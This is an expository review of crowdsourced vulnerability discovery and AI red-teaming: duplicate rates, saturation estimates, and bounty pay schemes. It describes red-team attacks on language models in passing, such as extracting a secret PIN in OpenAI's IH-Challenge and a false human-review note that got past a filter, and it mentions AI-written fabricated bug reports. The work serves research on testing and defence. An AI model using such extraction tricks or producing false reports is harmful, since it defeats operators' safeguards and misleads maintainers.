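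The rediscovery rate also varies with the severity of the flaws, but studies disagree about the direction. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe vulnerabilities but 28.1% of those one level down, which suggests that serious flaws are harder to find. In Atefi and colleagues' data, however, people rediscovered the most severe vulnerabilities most often in both browsers. The researchers attribute this partly to larger rewards, which attract more searching.

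These rates measure how often anyone else in the world reported the same flaw, not the chance that two particular testers will both find it. If 100 other people had been searching Chromium's stable releases at any one time, all with equal chances, a rate of 8.6% would mean that each had less than a 0.1% chance of finding a given known vulnerability before the patch. Doubling the number of people would raise the rate to about 16.5%, even though they would be just as independent. A developer with ten testers therefore can't estimate their expected overlap directly from a browser's bug tracker.

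The browser rates may also underestimate duplication in red-teaming, where flaws usually stay in place until the exercise ends. The older studies do show that outside finders of software flaws weren't mostly duplicating each other. About 85% of the valid Chromium reports described flaws that were new to Google.

### Duplicates in 2026

In 2026, maintainers of widely used open-source software began to describe different people reporting the same flaws. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security reports, wrote that the kernel's private security list was now getting duplicates every day, "something that never happened before", from people using the same or slightly different tools. He said the list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by the spring, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026).

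In May, Linus Torvalds complained that the list had become almost unmanageable. He blamed AI reports and "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, a news item from the Linux publication LWN. Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or telling people that the bug had been fixed weeks earlier.

Other projects had similar experiences. Lang (2026), a developer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues during the embargo, when finders and vendors keep a vulnerability secret while they prepare a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, which lets Linux and Windows computers share files, were being reported more than once.

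A third would be higher than any product's rate in the older studies, but it is one developer's impression, with no stated period or count. Tarreau and Torvalds gave no rate. Maintainers have to answer each duplicate, which may make duplicates seem more common than they are. Still, maintainers read the reports themselves, and their projects changed their procedures in response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, reports that the kernel's guide now sends fixes for bugs found with AI through the public process, while exploit details stay private. The guide's stated reason is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day."

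No one seems to have published a rate for 2026 comparable to those for the browsers. In the broadest study so far, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined more than 300,000 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The list gained 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among entries that named a finder, the number of different people or groups credited rose from 3,987 to 10,326. Newcomers received 70% of the credits, up from 51% the year before.

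Those figures show that many more people were finding vulnerabilities, but not how often they found the same ones, because the catalogue lists each vulnerability once and may not credit a second finder. Only 2.4–2.8% of entries in each quarter named an AI system as the finder, which Lbath and colleagues treat as a minimum because most entries mention no tool. They describe one case of repeated discovery in detail. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

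### Shared tools or more searching

Torvalds says testers have become less independent because they use the same tools. In 2005, Ozment had already listed similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery, but language models can affect more of the search, including which file to read, which possible flaw to investigate and when to stop. On the mailing list where Lang reported his duplicates, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question, so people should treat whatever it finds as already public.

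The use of AI tools has spread. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) tracked reports to the company's bug bounty programme for WordPress, software for building websites. Researchers said they had used AI for 16% of reports in late 2025 and about 66% in April 2026.

If Torvalds is right, hiring another person with the same model adds little, as in the calculation for testers who share a blind spot. In that case, the organiser should look for different tools and methods.

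The other explanation is that many more people are searching, and they reach the easy flaws sooner. A collision requires two reports of the same flaw, so if independent testers draw from the same pool of flaws, collisions grow roughly with the square of the number of reports. Tarreau's figures imply that reports to the kernel list rose about twentyfold. Collisions would then rise about 400-fold even if the testers were as independent as before, enough to turn one duplicate a year into more than one a day. The increase would be smaller if the new tools had also added flaws to the pool that nobody could find before.

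A larger pool seems to be part of the explanation. Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age was known, people reported severe vulnerabilities at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the second half of 2026 as in 2025. Those flaws can't have been easy for earlier testers to find. A new tool could have made them easy to find at about the same time for everyone who had it, in which case both explanations would be partly true.

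Volume alone also doesn't easily explain the timing. If people search independently at a steady pace and a vulnerability stays open for a month, a second report should arrive on the same day as the first only about one time in thirty. Browser rediscoveries were more concentrated than that even before language models, but "often on the same day" suggests a common cause. A new model might reach thousands of users at once, or a published fix might prompt many of them to use their tools to search the neighbouring code. The kernel's guide gives no count of same-day reports, so it is hard to know how much weight the timing deserves.

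However, Bagnall also says that the *invalid* reports Samba receives are "all invalid in their own ways". If the tools produced nearly identical output for everyone, they should repeat their mistakes as well as their discoveries. The mistakes apparently don't repeat, which suggests that testers find the same bugs because the bugs are there and within reach. This evidence is weak because there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and Samba's developers have little reason to sort false reports into groups.

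#### A small experiment with known flaws

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, came closer to measuring whether models find the same flaws. They gave three other models the files containing six vulnerabilities that public evidence linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had three attempts at each vulnerability, without seeing the fix or any description of the problem. Six of the 54 attempts found the intended vulnerability.

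OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six successes. It found a vulnerability in the FreeBSD operating system in all three attempts and one in FFmpeg, a video program, in two. It never found the intended vulnerability in the other four tasks, although it once came across one of those vulnerabilities while looking for another in the same file. Repeated attempts by the model mostly found the same vulnerabilities. Its five successes covered two tasks, whereas spreading them at random across all six would have covered nearly four on average.

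An Anthropic model found the FreeBSD vulnerability once. (David and Gervais call it Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to an Opus model from May 2025.) Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found none.

The FreeBSD vulnerability was the only one of the six that two models found. It was also the most straightforward, because the dangerous copying of data and its missing length check were visible in one place, which fits the easy-flaw explanation. The FFmpeg vulnerability, which GPT-5.5 found twice and the other models never found, fits the shared-tool explanation better. The experiment illustrates both mechanisms, but it covered only six vulnerabilities and used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it can't show which mechanism accounts for the duplicate reports the kernel receives. Yang and colleagues' larger test of six AI agents gives organisers some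 reason to vary the tools, since the agents together found many more flaws than the best one did alone.

#### What would settle it

The most useful data would be every report from one project, including duplicates, with the tool, model version, date and finder for each. An analyst could then compare pairs of testers who used the same tool with pairs who used different ones. If shared tools are the main cause of duplicates, the same-tool pairs should overlap much more, even when testers in both kinds of pair find equally many flaws. If the main cause is that some flaws are easy to find, overlap should depend mostly on the flaw, and people using different tools, or none, should find the same ones.

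The project would need to log searches as well as successful reports, because a week of searching that finds nothing is also evidence of how hard the remaining flaws are to find. A better design would randomly assign tools to testers, then have them attack software with planted flaws of varying difficulty. Random assignment would prevent skilled testers from all choosing the same tool, which could make the tool look responsible for results that came from their skill. Lbath and colleagues recommend that vulnerability records name the tool, which would at least make the simpler comparison possible.

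An organiser can make one fairly easy change before knowing whether shared tools or easy flaws cause the overlap. It can run the popular tools itself, fix or list what they find, and give the list to testers before they start. This reduces overlap in either case, because it removes the findings that shared tools would have produced and many of the easy flaws. Testing during development seems to have removed easy flaws from Chromium in much the same way. The next step depends more on the cause. If testers overlap because they share tools, the organiser should give new testers different ones. If they overlap because the flaws are easy to find, it should give new testers the time and expertise to look for harder flaws, whatever tools they use.

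### Overlap between AI red-teamers

No published study seems to have measured how often two people find the same flaw when they red-team the same AI model independently. The software rates can't be used instead, because a model has no faulty line of code to prove that two reports describe the same problem.

The closest evidence concerns which subjects testers attack, not which flaws they find. *STAR* compared conversations from its own exercise with those from Anthropic's exercise and DEF CON. It converted each conversation into numbers representing its meaning and plotted them so that similar conversations lay close together. The three exercises tended to occupy different parts of the plot, so testers within an exercise were attacking more similar subjects than testers in different exercises. One would expect this if the brief influences which subjects testers choose, but the exercises also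 used different testers and models.

The map labels conversations by exercise, not by tester, so a dense cluster could come from fifty people who had the same idea or from three who each tried it hundreds of times. The two cases would have opposite implications for hiring. Two conversations about the same subject may also expose different flaws.

Feffer and Sinha describe crowdworkers who kept returning to one easy kind of harm, which suggests that overlap can be high when testers are short of time and free to choose what to test. This observation is about kinds of harm, though, and doesn't show how often testers find the same individual flaw.

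Organisers could measure overlap in their own exercises with little extra work. They would need to keep duplicate reports instead of deleting them at triage, and record who submitted each report, when, and with which tools. Two reviewers could then sort the reports into distinct flaws without seeing the testers' names. If the reviewers often disagreed about which reports belonged together, the overlap rate would depend as much on the sorting as on the testers. If they mostly agreed, organisers could compare overlap among testers who had the same background, brief or model with overlap among those who didn't, and use the result to decide whom to hire next.

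## Whether a crowd runs out of flaws to find

When a red-teaming programme that used to find ten new flaws a week finds none, the crowd may have found them all, the remaining flaws may be ones that nobody can find under the current protocol, or the testers may have left for a programme that pays better. What the developer should spend money on next depends on which explanation is correct.

| Why new flaws stopped arriving | What the organiser would see | What to buy |
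|---|---|---|
| Testers have found them all | Testers still work and send duplicates, and a different protocol finds nothing either | Nothing more for this version |
| The rest are out of reach | Testers still work and send duplicates, but a different protocol finds new flaws | A better protocol |
| The testers have left | Hours worked and duplicates fall along with new flaws | Higher pay or new testers |

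The middle column assumes that known flaws stay in place during the test, as they usually do in red-teaming. If the developer fixes each flaw as testers report it, duplicates will eventually stop in all three cases.

### The dispute over software

Software researchers have argued for two decades about whether searching uses up the supply of vulnerabilities. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence that it does. Each release of a program ships with a fixed set of vulnerabilities. If people were finding a large share of them, new reports should become rarer as the release ages.

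Rescorla used the May 2003 version of ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities, to count the reports in each quarter after the release of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the counts, and neither showed a statistically significant decline for any of the systems. He then estimated when 1,391 vulnerabilities in a wider set of programs had first shipped, and examined those from each year between 1997 and 2000. Reports declined significantly only for the vulnerabilities from 1999.

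Pooling all the vulnerabilities produced a downward trend, with a half-life of about two and a half years. (Another passage gives three and a half, but the fitted curves imply between 2.3 and 2.8.) Rescorla thought the trend exaggerated the depletion, because a program released in 2001 could not have contributed a five-year-old vulnerability to data that ended in 2002. He concluded that the data were consistent with no depletion.

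The Red Hat data don't rule out depletion. Red Hat had only 51 vulnerabilities in under three years, and the fitted number of reports per quarter fell by 0.63 each quarter. That would be a steep decline if real, but the counts were too small and erratic to tell.

Ozment objected that ICAT was a poor source for this purpose. It left out many older vulnerabilities, and people who reported one often tested only the latest version, so the index could understate its age. Understating age makes depletion look faster, so correcting that error would have helped Rescorla's case. The statistical models also assume that the software stays the same apart from repairs, and that the analyst has adjusted for how hard people were searching.

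In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tried again with OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers made security a priority. OpenBSD has a public record of every change to its code, so they could trace when each vulnerability entered it. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and concentrated on the 87 already present in version 2.3, the first one they studied. Later features couldn't add to that group.

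Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. But the decline was slow. It became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, and half of the vulnerabilities went unreported for more than 2.6 years.

Ozment and Schechter also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. This estimate is much less certain than the decline. It comes from the only one of seven models that fitted the data acceptably, a logarithmic model by the reliability engineer John Musa. In the model's standard form, discoveries become rarer but never stop, so there is no final total. The fitted rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42 days. Extending the curve for another seven and a half years gives roughly 53 more discoveries, which is more than the estimated 42 remaining.

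The two studies' findings are closer than they appear. Rescorla's most generous estimate of the half-life was about two and a half years, and the OpenBSD median was at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's decline took six years to become clear, whereas Rescorla's data covered only about three years of FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. The OpenBSD study has better dates and a cleaner comparison, so it gives good reason to think that reports can decline as software ages, although it covers only one unusually careful project.

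Neither study measured search effort. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. Growth in the number of searchers could therefore have hidden a depletion of vulnerabilities in Rescorla's data, and waning interest in old code, rather than depletion, could have produced the decline in OpenBSD.

Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from one release to the next in both products, but in newly written code the rate fluctuated without clearly improving. New code kept adding vulnerabilities even as old code got safer, so a developer that keeps changing its product shouldn't expect the supply of flaws to run out.

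### Reports as bounty programmes age

Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (2020), plotted the reports that six HackerOne programmes had received since launch. Four of them, including PayPal and Airbnb, had an early burst of reports, which Walshe and Simpson attribute to automated searches for common flaws. After that, reports arrived at a fairly constant rate, whereas Maillart and colleagues had described a continuing decline.

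The rate could have stayed constant even if testers were using up the existing flaws, because the companies were still changing their products and HackerOne was still gaining testers. Walshe and Simpson also judged the trend from graphs of cumulative reports, without a statistical test, and a gentle slowdown is easy to miss on such a graph.

HackerOne's private records suggest that older bug bounty programmes receive fewer valid reports. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 3,800 observations from 2014 to 2020, each covering one programme for one month. They estimated that a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. That is a large difference, since the median programme received four.

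In the main results, age had a statistically significant effect only when Sridhar and Ng compared each programme with its own earlier months, not with other programmes. That comparison removes permanent differences between companies, but every programme gets older as time passes, so anything else that changed across HackerOne over those years could look like an effect of age. An earlier version of the research, also called *Hacking for Good*, did not confirm that reports decline with age. Sridhar and Ng also had no measure of how much of each company's software was open to testing. They suggest that opening more of it could offset the decline by giving testers new flaws to find.

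One way to find out whether testers have left is to pay more and see whether the reports come back. In July 2024, Google raised its top bug bounty rewards by about 200%, after leaving them largely unchanged since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that outsiders reported more high-value bugs afterwards. Some of these reports came from established researchers who had turned to harder targets, and others from a few very productive newcomers. Google evidently hadn't run out of serious bugs that outsiders could find. Wang and colleagues suspect that the easy bugs were closer to running out, so a programme that is nearly exhausted at its current rewards can still have plenty of bugs left to find at higher ones.

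If higher pay doesn't help, better tools might. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the vulnerability market built with researchers from MIT and Harvard. In the model, bounties were especially useful for less mature software, but paying for discovery tools was a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stock of unknown vulnerabilities. The finding about tools runs somewhat against HackerOne's commercial interest, though it comes from a model rather than a trial.

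### Estimating how many flaws remain

An organiser can estimate what testers have missed without years of reports, by counting the reports of each known flaw. If nearly every known flaw has several reports, testers have probably missed few of the flaws they could reach, but if most have only one, they have probably missed many more.

In a hypothetical exercise, 200 reports cover 60 distinct flaws. Testers report 30 of the flaws once, 15 twice, and the other 15 a total of 140 times.

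The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. Imagine setting aside one of the 200 reports at random. It would be new to someone who had read the other 199 only if it were the sole report of its flaw, which is true of 30 reports. The chance that the next report is new is therefore about

$$\frac{30}{200}=15\%.$$

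With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 22%.

A formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which ecologists use to count species, estimates how many flaws have no reports yet. If $f_1$ is the number of flaws reported once and $f_2$ the number reported twice, the estimate is

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{30^2}{2\times 15}=30.$$

Adding the 60 known flaws gives a total of 90.

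To see where this comes from, suppose there are $N$ equally easy flaws and each receives $\lambda$ reports on average. The expected numbers with zero, one and two reports are

$$Ne^{-\lambda},\qquad N\lambda e^{-\lambda},\qquad \tfrac12 N\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}.$$

The first quantity equals the square of the second divided by twice the third. Real flaws aren't equally easy to find, and in this exercise 15 of them averaged more than nine reports each. When difficulty varies, the formula tends to give too low an answer because the hardest flaws rarely receive even one report, so the total of 90 is a lower estimate.

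An organiser can use the two results together to decide whether to keep paying. If the 30 unseen flaws are equally easy to find, the 15% chance divides into 0.5% for each. Another 200 reports would then reveal about 19 of them, compared with 60 from the first 200. The organiser would have to read more than ten reports for each new flaw, up from about three.

### How the estimates go wrong

Both methods treat reports as independent draws from a fixed pool of flaws. Testers who share a tool or copy each other produce extra duplicates, which make the search look more complete than it is. A bounty that pays only the first finder can cause the opposite error, because people may not report flaws they think are already known. The organiser then sees too few duplicates and expects too many new flaws.

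The estimates also depend on how triage staff group the reports. If they split 10 of the 15 flaws with two reports into 20 flaws with one report each, the chance that the next report is new would rise from 15% to 25%, and Chao's estimate of the unseen flaws would rise from 30 to 250. Since flaws in AI models are so hard to group, an organiser should calculate the estimates under both a broad and a narrow grouping, and rely on them only if both groupings lead to the same decision.

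A flaw that no tester could reach has a detection probability of zero and never produces a report, so even perfect grouping can't reveal it, and it adds nothing to either formula. A model could have a thousand such flaws and the estimates would still be 15% and 30. For the ten testers under the current protocol in the earlier worked example, Chao's formula would give a total of about 61 flaws instead of 100, because it would miss all the unreachable flaws and underestimate the number of hard ones.

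Counting the flaws that a test can't reach requires information from outside the test. In *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments*, Llansó and McNeil start with the size of the program. For an operating system with 50 million lines of code, they assume 2.2 defects per thousand lines and that 1% of defects are exploitable, which gives 1,100 vulnerabilities. Subtracting 86 known vulnerabilities leaves an estimated 1,014 unknown ones. With other defect rates they consider plausible, that estimate falls to 414 or rises to 2,364. AI models lack even this rough starting point, because nobody knows how many flaws to expect per billion parameters.

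A more practical check is to give a few testers a different protocol, such as access to the model's internals, and see whether they find flaws the others missed.

### Why duplicates are worth keeping

A programme that deletes duplicate reports loses the data it needs to tell whether it is saturated. In the example, the organiser would be left with a list of 60 flaws. That list could have come from 60 reports, each of a different flaw, in which case the search had barely started, or from 2,000 reports in which every flaw appeared dozens of times.

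Counting duplicates also helps show whether testers have left. If 50 reports arrive every week and the share of new flaws falls from 40% to 2%, the testers are still working but have little left to find. If reports fall from 50 to five and two of the five are new, the share is still 40%, and people have more likely stopped looking. These two cases would look almost the same if only new flaws were recorded, because the weekly count would fall from 20 to one in the first and to two in the second.

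Reports don't record unsuccessful searches, so organisers should also ask testers to log their hours, or count attempts automatically where the testing software allows it. They should count each tester only once per flaw, so that one person submitting the same jailbreak eight times doesn't make it look easy to find.

### What changes with AI models

The estimates assume a fixed pool of flaws, but developers often change a model while people are still testing it. A new version may have abilities that create new ways to fail. A new safeguard can block many known attacks but introduce flaws of its own. For example, the false note about human review that got past one of Anthropic's early filters was useful only because the filter existed. A developer that combines reports from before and after such a change is counting some flaws that no longer exist.

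The simplest remedy is to start a new count with each version and rerun the known attacks on it. If 55 of the 60 old flaws remain, the earlier reports are still a reasonable guide to what testers can find. If only five remain, the target is largely new, and a lack of new reports last month is very little evidence that testers have run out of flaws to find.

New tools can uncover more flaws even when the target stays the same. Ozment pointed out that a new technique for finding vulnerabilities may cause a sudden burst of reports, which breaks the assumption that discoveries are independent. In 2026, reports of severe software vulnerabilities at least ten years old surged, which suggests that many serious flaws can go unreported for years. A developer should therefore treat saturation as specific to the model, protocol and tools used, and test again when any of them changes.

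Industry-wide totals are weak evidence of whether a crowd runs out of flaws to find. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counted 210% more valid AI reports than in the previous year, but the number of programmes that covered AI or received a valid AI report rose by 270%, so reports per programme fell by about 16%. Testers could have been spread more thinly, the new programmes could have been smaller or less active, or flaws could have been harder to find.

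### When testers find nothing at all

Some tests end without a single failure. If failures are independent and each trial has probability $p$ of producing one, the chance of none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a developer samples 3,000 conversations at random from ordinary use and finds no failures, it can use the statistical rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. For a product with a million conversations a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures daily.

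The rule requires independent trials, a random sample of the use the developer cares about, and a judge that recognises every failure. If the judge misses half the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

Adversarial attempts don't meet these conditions. A tester chooses each prompt in response to the last refusal, so 400 versions of one idea may provide little more information than a single attempt. The prompts also aren't a random sample of anything. Most users never attack the model, so flaws may appear far less often in ordinary use than under attack, but a criminal needs only one method that works and can then reuse it. After 3,000 failed attacks, the developer can't conclude that the next attacker has less than a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

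The rule can work if each tester, rather than each attempt, counts as one trial. Suppose a developer picks 30 people at random from a large pool of security professionals, has each of them attack the model separately for a week, and none succeeds. The developer can then be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the pool would succeed under the same conditions. Reducing that bound to 1% would take about 300 testers, and no improvement in the protocol would lower that number. But the result applies only to people like those in the pool, working with the same time and tools, and a determined attacker may have more of both.

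## What pay, entry rules and report handling change

Pay is part of the protocol, but it also affects how many testers turn up and who they are, so an organiser who changes it affects both the test and the recruitment. A specialist who normally bills by the hour may ignore a bounty that pays only for results, while a student with free evenings may welcome it.

### Six ways to pay

| Scheme | What it rewards | What it discourages | What happens as the crowd grows |
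|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Time, including searches that find nothing | Extra effort on a hard flaw | Cost rises in step, and each tester earns the same |
| Fee to everyone who reports a valid flaw | Valid reports, even of common flaws | Long searches that may fail | The organiser pays repeatedly for the same flaws |
| Bounty for the first finder only | Speed, and flaws that others miss | Careful checking, and reporting likely duplicates | Each tester expects to earn less |
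| Pot shared among all who succeed | Success where few others manage it | Sharing methods | Shares shrink unless the pot grows too |
| Contest prize | Beating the other testers | Effort by people who expect to lose | Each tester's chance of winning falls |
| Retainer | Availability and long study of one system | Urgency | Standby costs rise even if nobody finds anything |

Only hourly pay and retainers give testers the same income whether or not they find anything. They suit an organiser who needs honest records of failed searches, for example to judge whether testing has reached saturation. But a retainer competes with the organiser's other schemes for testers' attention. In December 2024, Google offered a large grant, which works much like a retainer, to a small group of its best outside researchers. Wang and colleagues say the grant drew their attention away from the ordinary bounty.

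The effect of crowding is easiest to calculate for a first-finder bounty. Suppose a flaw carries a bounty of $1,000, and $n$ independent testers each have detection probability $p$. If every finder received the full fee, each tester would expect to earn $1,000p$ however many others took part. Under the first-finder rule, the organiser pays at most once, so if all the finders are equally likely to be first, each tester expects

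$$\frac{1000\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]}{n}.$$

| Testers | Expected pay, easy flaw ($p=0.1$) | Expected pay, hard flaw ($p=0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $65 | $9.56 |
| 100 | $10 | $6.34 |

Being in a crowd of 100 reduces a tester's expected pay for the easy flaw by 90%, but for the hard one by only 37%. If the organiser doubled the bounty on the hard flaw, looking for it would pay better on average than looking for the easy one in a crowd of 100, though not for someone searching alone. A first-finder rule can therefore push testers towards hard flaws, as long as they don't leave.

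Some testers will leave. If looking for the easy flaw takes an hour, and a tester could earn $50 in that hour elsewhere, the bounty is worth pursuing only if there are 16 or fewer testers. Raising it to $2,000 would make it worthwhile for up to 39, but the chance that at least one finds the flaw would rise only from 81% to 98%.

A fixed $1,000 pot, divided equally among everyone who finds the flaw, gives the same expected pay as the first-finder bounty in this example. But finders have no reason to rush, and later finders still have a reason to report. The organiser then receives the duplicate reports it needs to estimate how many flaws remain.

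### A pot that grows with the crowd

OpenAI used a shared pot to test a model it had trained to resist conflicting instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the "instruction hierarchy", under which a model should obey the company deploying it when a user's request conflicts with that company's instructions. In one kind of task, the model has to keep a PIN secret while a tester tries to extract it. A program decides whether the attack succeeded, so nobody has to read reports.

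The testers were 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to PhDs. Each was asked to attack ten combinations of a model and a task type, without repeating a task type. In addition to base pay, OpenAI offered a bounty for each combination, set at $30 per worker assigned to it. Most combinations had 17 workers and therefore a bounty of $510, which OpenAI distributed among the workers who succeeded.

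Guo and colleagues wanted people to work hard on difficult tasks and keep their methods to themselves, because sharing methods would make individual workers look more capable than they were. If winners split the $510 equally, a lone winner received all of it, while 17 winners would have received $30 each.

| Target | Success rate | Average attempts per task | Estimated value of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
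| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | $83 |
| GPT-5-Mini with extra training | 11.7% | 52 | $225 |
| The same, with a second check on its answers | 7.1% | 43 | $302 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes equal shares, 17 workers per combination and the same chance of success for everyone attacking a given target. It shows how the pot automatically raised the reward for breaking a stronger model.

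Workers made more attempts against the trained model. Higher pay for success may explain this, but a harder target will lead to more attempts whatever the pay, because a worker can stop after succeeding. Attempts also fell when OpenAI added the second check, even though success then paid the most. Some workers may have decided the task was hopeless.

OpenAI didn't vary the pay, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the pot worked better than a flat fee. The results also seem incomplete. If 127 workers had each finished ten assignments, there would be 1,270 results, but the published total is 804. If workers skipped the tasks they thought they would fail, the true success rates would be lower.

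The growing pot avoids the main drawback of a first-finder bounty. On average, each worker earns $30 multiplied by the chance that at least one person succeeds. Against the trained model, that is about $3.50 for someone working alone and $26 for each member of a group of 17. But each added person costs the organiser another $30 plus base pay.

The protection against sharing is weaker. A lone winner who helps a friend gives up half of the $510, so the pair gains nothing. But if five other people have already succeeded, the winner's share is $85, and helping a friend would raise the pair's total to $146. Friends who split their earnings therefore have a reason to cooperate on easier tasks.

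This scheme suits an organiser who wants to know how many people can defeat a model. It works less well for finding new flaws, because 17 workers who used the same trick would all receive a share.

### What higher rewards bought Google

The best evidence that pay changes what testers find comes from Google's July 2024 increase in rewards for finding flaws. The maximum reward for flaws in the most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive systems stayed the same. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July onwards.

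| | Bugs per month, before | After | Average payment, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| Bugs in the most sensitive systems | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 |
| Bugs from exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 5.7 | $5,064 | $11,567 |

Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in pay. For all bugs it was about 0.2, so doubling the average payment would bring about 20% more bugs. For the most sensitive systems it was 7.2, but that estimate is based on only about six bugs before the increase and 20 after, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.

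The extra bugs cost Google roughly $11,500 each, as its monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. Much of the increase went to higher rewards for bugs that researchers might have reported anyway. A developer whose researchers respond similarly to higher rewards could probably save money by raising them only for the flaws it most wants reported.

The effect on the total number of bugs is also less certain than the effect on the most valuable ones. A separate programme for Google's cloud products opened in October 2024 and brought its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues left out all cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but the number of bugs in the most sensitive systems still rose significantly.

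The elasticities are also imprecise because average payments evidently depend on which bugs are reported as well as on posted rewards. In two Google programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though posted rewards hadn't changed. The elasticities therefore don't isolate the response to changes in posted rewards.

The increase didn't noticeably raise the number of newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs while using Google's products and would report them for any reasonable sum, while professionals go where the pay is best. If so, higher rewards mainly attract professionals rather than large numbers of new participants. Google may also have benefited more because no other large programme raised its rewards in the same period. If all AI developers raised their rewards at once, they would mostly compete for the same professionals.

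### Getting testers to check their own reports

Bounties also attract reports that turn out to be wrong. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built an economic model to explain why. A researcher spends $t$ hours searching and $v$ hours checking the results. The search produces $D(t)$ suspected bugs, of which a fraction $\Phi$ are real. If each real bug earns a bounty $b$ and an hour of the researcher's time is worth $W$, the researcher's payoff is

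$$b\,\Phi D(t)-W(t+v).$$

Time spent checking only reduces the payoff, because the researcher loses nothing by submitting an invalid report. Someone interested only in money would therefore set $v$ to zero and submit everything, leaving the organisation to do the checking.

Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies: accepting reports only from people with a good record of accuracy, limiting how many reports each person can submit, and deducting money for each invalid report. They calculated the most each could increase the organisation's benefit after subtracting bounties and the cost of processing reports.

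| Policy | Researchers equally good at checking | Some worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy requirement | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

When researchers differed, deductions worked best because each person could decide how much checking was worthwhile. A limit on reports had to be set carefully, since a loose one had no effect and a tight one discouraged people from searching at all. The percentages come from invented values, such as a valid report being worth ten times the cost of reading it, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers. The model also leaves out duplicate reports. If only the first finder is paid, a researcher who stops to check may lose the bounty to somebody who didn't, so a larger crowd would probably make careless reporting worse.

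Real programmes have had some success with these policies. According to Laszka and colleagues, HackerOne said that its share of invalid submissions fell from 54% to about 25% after it introduced accuracy requirements and limits on reports. These percentages don't measure how many valid reports the rules kept out.

In 2026, for example, Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once after a flood of convincing but false AI-written ones, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026). Bynario, an Italian start-up using an OpenAI model, found more than 50 potential flaws in macOS in three weeks. One could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple's system rejected the report because Bynario had reached its limit. If Apple had used a deduction for invalid reports instead of a limit, Bynario could have submitted the report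 and accepted the risk of being wrong.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

The software project curl went further and stopped paying for reports. Its code transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of installations, but only a small team maintains it. During 2025 the team received a growing number of AI-written reports about problems that didn't exist. In its notice ending the bounty, the team wrote that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

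The curl project ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the flood of reports subsided. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, acknowledged in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move might have been part of the reason. He found GitHub's reporting system unsuitable, partly because the team couldn't publish invalid reports or label them as AI slop. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

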